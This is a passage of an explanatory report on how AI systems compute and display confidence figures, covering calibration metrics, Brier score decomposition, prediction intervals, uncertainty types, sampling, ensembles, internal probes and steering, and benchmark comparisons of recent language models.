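# Displaying a model's uncertainty to its users: what self-reported confidence can and cannot tell them

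## What does a confidence figure claim, and what would make it true?

Many AI systems attach a sign of confidence to their output. A chatbot may put a percentage under an answer, a medical program may give a patient's risk of cancer, and a forecast may come with a range. People who cannot check every output use these signs to help decide which outputs to rely on. We can test fairly precisely whether the signs deserve that trust, because weather forecasters and medical statisticians have spent decades working out how to grade probabilities against outcomes.

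When someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, the answer might appear with the words "90% confident" under it. The figure could be the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, or the extent to which the sources behind it agree. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, report readings close to each of these among chatbot users. These readings can easily give different results for the same answer. If an answer makes ten statements and the only false one is the dose, it is 90% right by share but wrong as a whole.

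Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots, treat confidence as the probability that an answer is correct. They ask the model for this probability along with its answer. The probability it gives is its *stated confidence* (called "verbalized confidence" in many papers).

### Calibration

One answer settles almost nothing. If the advice about the medicines turns out wrong, a figure of 90% allowed for that, and if it turns out right, 60% would have allowed for it too. What would make the figure true is a fact about a group: of all the answers that the system gives at 90%, about 90% are right. *Calibration* is this agreement at every level:

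P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p in use

Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that calibration can be measured only over a whole dataset, not on a single prediction.

A confidence figure can be accurate for a whole set of questions but misleading for some of them. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. If 80 of the questions were about geography, with 78 right answers, and 20 were about drug doses, with 12, then a user who asks about doses sees "90%" when the system is right on only 60% of such questions. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that any one person belongs to infinitely many subgroups, and that the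 risk changes with the choice of subgroup. A calibration result therefore describes a particular set of questions, and its usefulness to a user depends on how closely those questions resemble the user's own.

Now a system that misses. It gives 100 answers at 90%, and 72 are right. The gap is 18 points, in the direction of overconfidence. Real systems use many levels, so a summary has to combine many gaps, and the usual one is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the size of the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

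ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean stated confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

Here all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.18. The result depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ConfidenceBench* when they apply the measure to language models. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at 81% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 99%, of which 40 are right, ten equal bins separate the two groups. Confidence and accuracy differ by 19 points in each group, so the ECE is 0.19. Five equal bins put the groups together, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero.

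### The Brier score

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the 72 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 28 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 23.4, which averages to 0.234 over the 100 answers. If the system had shown 72% for every answer, the score would have been 0.202.

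The difference between the two scores is 0.0324, which is 0.18 squared, and this is no accident. If answers are right with frequency q and the system shows p each time, the expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying out gives p² − 2pq + q, and that equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The displayed figure p does not affect q(1 − q). Miscalibration adds (p − q)², which is zero only when p equals the true frequency q, so any other figure scores worse on average. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Because the error is squared, small errors add little, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. For example, a figure that is 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01.

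Comparing raw Brier scores can mislead, because part of each score does not depend on the confidence displayed. A program that guesses at random among four options and shows 25% each time scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. That is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.202 of a system that is right 72% of the time and shows exactly 72%. The guesser scores better only because 25% is further from 50% than 72% is. A low score also does not prove good calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulated medical tasks, predictions that put every risk 10 points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions on a task with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1 had a median of 0.167.

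### Calibrated and useless

A system that shows 72% on every answer, and is right 72% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its users learn nothing about which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a system that always shows 60%. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a similar example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25, where lower is better.

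A constant figure lacks *discrimination*, the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so subtracting 20 points from every figure leaves it unchanged.

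Suppose the system still gets 72 of 100 right but now shows 90% on 70 answers, of which 63 are right, and 30% on the other 30, of which 9 are right. It is as well calibrated as before. The AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 0.81, and the Brier score has fallen from 0.202 to 0.126. So the Brier score responds to both properties, and a decomposition that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step pulls them apart:

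Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here wₖ is the share of answers at confidence level pₖ, qₖ is the share of those that are right, and ȳ is the overall accuracy. The first sum, "reliability", is the penalty for miscalibration. It is 0.0324 for the system that always showed 90% and zero for the other two. The second sum, "resolution", which is subtracted, is closely related to discrimination. It is zero for any system that always shows the same figure and 0.0756 for the system with two levels. The last term, 0.2016, depends only on the overall accuracy of 72%.

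Miscalibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Someone who knows that the answers a system marks "90%" are right 72% of the time can relabel them, at least for questions of the same kind. But if the system gives every answer the same figure, relabelling can't make that figure separate right answers from wrong ones. Weak separation is a problem even when calibration is good. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

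### Ranges and lists

Confidence in a numerical answer is usually given as a range, and ranges with very different meanings look identical on a screen. A *confidence interval* is a range for an average or other fixed property of a population, while a *prediction interval* is a range for one new case. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson in a statistics course, calculates both for skin cancer deaths in American states, using a straight line fitted to latitude. At 40 degrees north, the line gives 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all places at that latitude is 144.6 to 155.6. The 95% prediction interval for a single place there is 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide.

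The formulas differ by a single 1:

confidence interval: ŷ ± t × √(MSE × h)

prediction interval: ŷ ± t × √(MSE × (1 + h))

In both, ŷ is the estimate, t is a multiplier that grows with the confidence level, and MSE measures how far individual places scatter around the line. The quantity h is 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x is the latitude in question, x̄ is the average latitude in the data and n is the number of places. It shrinks as data accumulate, so the confidence interval can shrink almost to nothing. The 1 in the prediction interval remains, because individual places still scatter around their average however precisely we know it. A patient who mistakes a narrow confidence interval for the range of their own likely outcomes will greatly underestimate how much those outcomes could vary.

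The percentage on a range is again a frequency over many uses. Course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute explain this for prediction intervals. If you repeatedly draw a sample, compute a 95% interval from it, and take one new observation, 95% of the intervals will contain their own new observation. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, even experienced researchers misread the 95% on a confidence interval as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. Under the theory that produces these intervals, a particular interval either contains the true value or does not.

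A *prediction set* extends the idea to answers that are not numbers. It might be a list of diagnoses that should include the correct one for nine patients in ten, and conformal prediction is a method for sizing such lists with the help of cases whose answers are known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate two promises that a set C(X) for a case X could carry, with δ as the tolerated rate of misses:

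marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ

conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − δ, for almost every x

Marginal coverage is the share of all cases in which a model's list of possible answers includes the right one. Because it is an average, high coverage on geography questions can hide low coverage on drug doses. High coverage also doesn't make a list informative. A list of every disease in the textbook always contains the right one but doesn't narrow the diagnosis, just as a constant confidence of 72% can match a model's overall accuracy without showing which answers are more likely to be right.

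### Inside the model and about the model

A user who sees a confidence figure of 50% cannot tell from it whether looking further would help, because the figure can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. With a fair coin, even the best possible model of the toss gives heads 50%. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the thing predicted and which more data would not remove. With a coin that may be bent and that nobody has tossed yet, heads is also at 50%, but because of a lack of knowledge. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the two cases yield exactly the same number, since averaging over every possible bias from 0 to 1 gives one half, and so does certainty that the coin is fair. Another of their examples, whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, is closer to what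 people ask chatbots. Someone who has to guess is at 50%, and a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

Now suppose someone swaps the coin halfway through the tosses. The record so far supports a narrow, correctly calculated estimate of the bias, but that estimate describes a coin no longer being tossed. *Model uncertainty* is the chance that the model itself is wrong in this way, in its assumptions, form or scope. The intervals in the Penn State lesson are subject to the same risk. They hold if the true relation is a straight line, if the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, and if the latitude lies within the range of the data. Neither formula accounts for the chance that one of these conditions fails.

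Authors use "model uncertainty" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Valdenegro-Toro uses it for all epistemic uncertainty and computes it from the disagreement among several trained versions of a network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for doubt about the right type of model. They call doubt about how well training has found the best model of that type "approximation uncertainty", and they warn against confusing the two. For very flexible models, such as neural networks, they think doubt about the type nearly disappears, but only if the other assumptions are taken for granted, including that the coin has not been swapped. In the rest of this report, the term keeps its wide meaning, which covers assumptions, form and scope.

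The two senses can differ by a factor of ten. Barreñada and colleagues estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for 100 patients with tens of thousands of models, trained on synthetic records that imitate real ones. They first varied only which 10,000 records went into training. For the average patient, 95% of the estimates lay within 4 percentage points of one another. Then they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, all within ordinary practice. The spread grew to 39 points for the average patient and reached 99 for one patient. Across patients as a group, the models separated cancers from harmless tumours about equally well in both comparisons, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93.

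Any one of those models could have printed a correct 4-point range next to its estimate. That range would describe uncertainty within the model, which is how far the estimate might move with a different sample but the same recipe, measurements and hospital. It would not cover uncertainty about the model, which is whether the recipe, measurements and hospital suit the patient. Researchers found the 39 points only by building thousands of other models.

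## Where does the number on the screen come from?

Two apps can show different confidence figures under the same answer from the same model, because developers can compute the figure in several ways. An app might use the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or ask the model for a number. It might also ask the question many times, compare several models, or read the model's internal state with a small extra program.

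Take a question with a known answer: which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics? It was St. Louis, although the International Olympic Committee first chose Chicago. Imagine that one language model, Model A, answers "St. Louis" and another, Model B, answers "Chicago". These are invented but mutually consistent figures that an app could show:

| Source of the figure | Model A: "St. Louis" (right) | Model B: "Chicago" (wrong) |
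|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact words | 32% | 93% |
| Same probability, adjusted for length | 68% | 96% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 60% | 100% |
| Average of five models | 60% (range 30–90%) | 97% (range 95–99%) |
| Probe of the internal state | 70% | 35% |

The wrong answer gets the higher figure in every row except the last.

### Output probabilities

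A classifier, a program that picks from a fixed list, first computes a score z for each option. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose Model A had to choose among St. Louis, Chicago and Paris, and its scores were 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. This step doesn't compare the percentages with how often the classifier is right. Doubling every score would keep the same order but change the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%. The percentages also add up to 100 whatever is on the list, so removing St. Louis would raise Chicago from 30% to 75%.

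A language model does the same with a much longer list. Its options are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it runs the softmax again for every token it writes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, write the probability of a whole answer s to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

P(s | x) = Π P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

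Suppose Model A begins its answer with "St." with a probability of 50%, continues with "Louis" with a probability of about 100%, and then stops with a probability of 64%. Multiplying these gives "St. Louis" a probability of 32%. None of these numbers is the probability that the Games took place in St. Louis. "Louis" is almost certain because hardly anything else could follow "St." here, and the 64% reflects how likely the model is to stop rather than add "Missouri". Model A also gives "St. Louis, Missouri" 18% and "It was St. Louis" 10%, so the three wordings of the right answer total 60%. "Chicago" has 30% and "Paris" 10%.

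Long answers get low products simply because they multiply more numbers below 1. A common correction, which Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, averages the logarithms of the n token probabilities:

length-normalised probability = exp((1/n) Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x))

For Model A, this correction gives the cube root of 0.32, or 68%, though it is hard to say what that is the probability of. Farquhar and colleagues note that the correction has had some practical success but little theoretical justification.

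Even the 60% probability that the model answers St. Louis, in any wording, only describes what text the model tends to produce. A model trained to predict text can learn a widespread mistake as readily as a fact, so a probable answer may still be false. Token probabilities can still be informative, especially in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and wording doesn't matter. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models on such questions without step-by-step reasoning. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

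That advantage is less dependable in models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has often settled the answer, so the last token looks nearly certain. Stated confidence did better in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons on reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, answers with higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

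### Asking the model

Many services don't release token probabilities, so developers often ask the model how confident it is. The model generates "90%" one token at a time, as it does all its text, without looking up a record of past errors.

The number's meaning depends on when the model is asked for it. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a figure requested before the model starts work estimates the chance that it will solve the question, while one requested afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence figure, so it requires access to token probabilities.

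The number also depends on how the model is asked for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent ways, such as requesting the chance that the answer was wrong. The figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and the new wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold. The confidence the models gave with their answers still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, though these rest on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other.

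Smaller models can be far less consistent. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models from the Qwen2.5 family for a number from 0 to 100. Separately, they offered the models a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

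p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and in 26.8% of those cases they passed. Across all questions, the number and the choice had a rank correlation of −0.07, so they were practically unrelated.

Training can change the confidence a model states. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers per question from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and trained it to state a confidence that matched the share that were right. The first attempt used only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Adding the questions that the model usually got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774. But almost every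 stated confidence was then either 5% or 95%, and accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%.

### Asking many times

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, favoring more probable tokens, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose Model A answers a question ten times and names St. Louis six times, Chicago three times and Paris once. Then 60% of its answers match the most common one.

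To count agreement, a program has to recognise that "St. Louis" and "It was St. Louis" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, does this in three steps. It samples several answers, ten in their main experiments. It then uses a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, it adds up the probabilities within each group c and measures how spread out the groups are:

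P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), over all groups c

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c | x). Model A's semantic entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. Without the grouping, Model A's five wordings would give 1.50, because "St. Louis" and "St. Louis, Missouri" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy is a score, not a percentage, so an app has to convert it to display a chance of being right.

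Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping requires judgement and can go wrong. When a model answered a question about a launch date sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful.

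If we ask Model B ten times, it gives the answer "Chicago" every time. Agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, but the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random sample would probably have given a different answer. They say it does not cover consistent errors like this one.

How common these repeated errors are depends on which errors you count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B repeated the identical output ten times for about 12% of its false answers on one dataset. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, one model repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples, and the other repeated two of its eight. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers only errors made with high confidence, and over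 68% of one class of these persisted across ten samples. Confident errors are the ones that most need a warning, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models.

Larger models do not escape the problem. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), such errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. Reasoning has a mixed effect. Althoubi measures how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the samples are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong samples match is

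C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Model A's four wrong samples, three for Chicago and one for Paris, give C = 0.5, while Model B's give 1. Switching on reasoning in the same model raised C in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems. When a reasoning model is wrong, repeated sampling is therefore less likely to reveal it. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

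### Several models instead of one

Ten samples from Model A show how much one network's answers vary, but not how different the answers would be if its training had gone differently. Developers can test this with an *ensemble*, a group of networks they train for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Suppose four retrained copies of Model A give St. Louis probabilities of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%. The average of all five networks, including Model A's 60%, is 60%.

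Five networks that all gave 60% would have the same average, so the spread carries extra information. A standard formula separates it out. If p̄ is the average of the M networks' probabilities and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + disagreement

For Model A and its copies, the total entropy of 0.673 is the sum of the average entropy, 0.556, and the disagreement term, 0.117. For five networks that all predict 60%, the disagreement is zero. Researchers interpret the disagreement term as epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce, and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

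Ensembles approximate a calculation from Bayesian statistics. In principle, one would average over every possible setting θ of the network's parameters, weighting each by its probability given the training data D:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

Modern networks have too many parameters to average predictions over every plausible set of values, and training even a handful of large language models is expensive. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes cover approximations that need less computation. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and treats the variation between runs as if it came from different networks. Bayes by backpropagation learns a range of plausible values for each parameter and makes predictions with values drawn from those ranges.

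None of this helps with Model B. If its training text often names Chicago, copies trained on that text will probably learn the same mistake, so the spread between them will stay small.

### Reading the internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from such a list, h, whether the answer is right. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record h each time, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b:

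P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Geometrically, h is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and w is a direction in that space. The further h lies along w, the higher the probe's figure.

Probes can pick up information that other methods miss. On 1,000 trivia questions, Cacioli measured an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the spread of the first token's probabilities, and between 0.619 and 0.837 for probes, depending on the layer and token probed. The difference can be larger on questions that invite popular misconceptions. On a test of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

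A probe doesn't necessarily detect falsehood. It might give Model B's answer 35% only because the model often goes wrong on questions about early Olympic Games, even if nothing in the model's internal state marks "Chicago" as false. Ghosh and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut with probes that predicted whether a model's sampled answers would vary. In 9 of 11 comparisons on factual questions, at the layer where the probe first became useful, it did no better than a simple program that used only the words of the question. Such shortcuts may fail on new topics. A probe that Farquhar and colleagues built as a comparison got worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

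Information found inside a network may also be present in its output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and it answered "yes" to every one. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already reached 0.89. The model always scored "yes" higher, but the gap was generally wider for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any probe.

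### When stated confidence forms

A model could work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or it could report an assessment it formed earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, by changing the model's internal state and observing the effect on its stated confidence.

The line break right after the answer mattered most. When the researchers copied the model's internal state at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. They also blocked the model's access to parts of the text as it wrote the confidence figure. Blocking the line break changed about 21% of the figures, while blocking the question and answer had no more effect than a control change, which altered about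 10%.

A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so its state at the line break can't depend on a request that comes later. The results suggest that the model automatically assesses its answer just after giving it, then retrieves that assessment when asked. Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main way the model arrives at its stated confidence, but probably not the only one. The assessment is also more than a copy of the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the state at the line break explained 38%.

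In multiple-choice tests, where the model has read all the options before answering, the process can start earlier. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a confidence signal in the same model just before it answers. Stated confidence and token probabilities both appear to partly reflect that signal, which predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC 0.59).

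In a further experiment, Kumaran asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, and only later let them choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remaining part of the labelled-scale ratings still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). A displayed "90%" may therefore partly indicate how likely the model is to stick with its answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right.

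### The gap between internal signal and stated confidence

A probe can estimate a model's accuracy from its internal state, yet the model doesn't state that estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked on new questions. In the Qwen model they examined most closely, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

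They then compared the probes' directions u and v using *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the internal state along one probe's direction would barely change the other probe's reading. This fits the view that the network estimates how likely an answer is to be right largely separately from choosing which figure to output.

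Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still give correlated readings. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart, yet taller people tend to be heavier. The covariance of the probes' readings across questions is uᵀΣv, where Σ describes how the internal states vary together, and this can be large even when u · v is zero. A cosine similarity near zero is also common by chance. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, roughly the size of these models' internal states, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 1/√4,000, or 0.016. The result shows that the directions are not aligned, but it is not evidence that anything in the network suppresses the accuracy signal.

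Comparing a single direction for each quantity could miss shared structure, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten. The average angles between the sets were 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets. This strengthens the case that these models represent the two quantities separately. But the result depends on how a direction is defined. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average state for low values from the average state for high values, the similarity between the directions reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 if the model also had to solve the problem in the same response. They call this drop "reasoning contamination".

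Work on larger models also suggests that stated confidence is related to the evidence for an answer. Kumaran compared the direction for stated confidence with the direction for token probabilities and found similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 31B and about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B. These findings do not contradict Miao and Ungar, because token probabilities are not the same as accuracy, but they are a reason not to assume that Miao and Ungar's result holds for every model and every internal signal.

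Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information but fail to report it. The probe results alone support a weaker claim, because a probe trained on questions with known answers may find a pattern that no later part of the network uses. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) provides better evidence about what inflates the figures. It traces much of the excess to a small group of network components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Altering just ten of them improved calibration considerably.

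Miao and Ungar narrowed the gap by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the internal state while the model writes. Their procedure first uses the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, after adjusting the probe on held-out data. It then adds the stated-confidence direction v to the state h with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Trials on other questions show how far each value of α moves the stated confidence, so the procedure can use the value that should bring it to the target. If the target for Model B were 35%, steering would lower its stated confidence from 95% to about 35%. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in the Llama model, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

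These are large improvements, but the better estimate comes from the probe, and steering only gets the model to output it. A developer with access to the model's internal state could display the probe's estimate directly, but would still need questions with known answers to train the probe. When the probe is wrong, steering reproduces its error in the model's stated confidence.

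## How well does stated confidence match accuracy in current models?

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. On easy trivia, some recent models' stated confidence is within a few percentage points of their accuracy. On research problems in mathematics, the stated confidence of one of the strongest models of 2026 averaged 62%, but it succeeded only 10% of the time.

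### Fifteen models on private questions

ConfidenceBench has 200 four-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote and keep private so that models can't train on them. Fifty require spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Fifty require exact arithmetic, and fifty require a particular word from a well-known book. The last fifty are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models answer with a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt defines 25 as a random guess. Fifteen models answered every question three times. A refusal counted as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favoured models that decline the hard questions.

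The table gives some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the accuracy figures as ȳ(1 − ȳ), is the Brier score each model would have had if it had shown its overall accuracy next to every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
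| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score. Gemini answers more questions correctly, but Claude's confidence figures are more informative. They bring its score 0.079 below what it would be if Claude stated the same confidence for every answer, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. A ranking by Brier score doesn't show this difference because the score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination.

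By the same comparison, the human volunteer's confidence was the most informative, with an improvement of 0.103. This was one person, with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.002 worse than the two leading models' scores, which varied by more than that between runs.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.1 was one of them, at 0.191, but its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a constant figure would have scored 0.220. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were about as useful as reporting 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were less useful than a constant figure. Nearly all of them were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to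 whether the answer was right.

Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. Size was a better guide, as the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. More reasoning also seemed to help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at the low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest, although scores at the low setting varied by 0.016 between runs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

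Models can also be underconfident. On the unknowable questions, the best models stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some options were more likely than others.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly committing to an analysis plan. On average, the models were 88% confident but answered 79% of the questions correctly. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and school reading tests, but they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam and on spotting made-up answers.

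These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real chance. If Sᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, then a guess of k years with a margin of r is right with probability

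P = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

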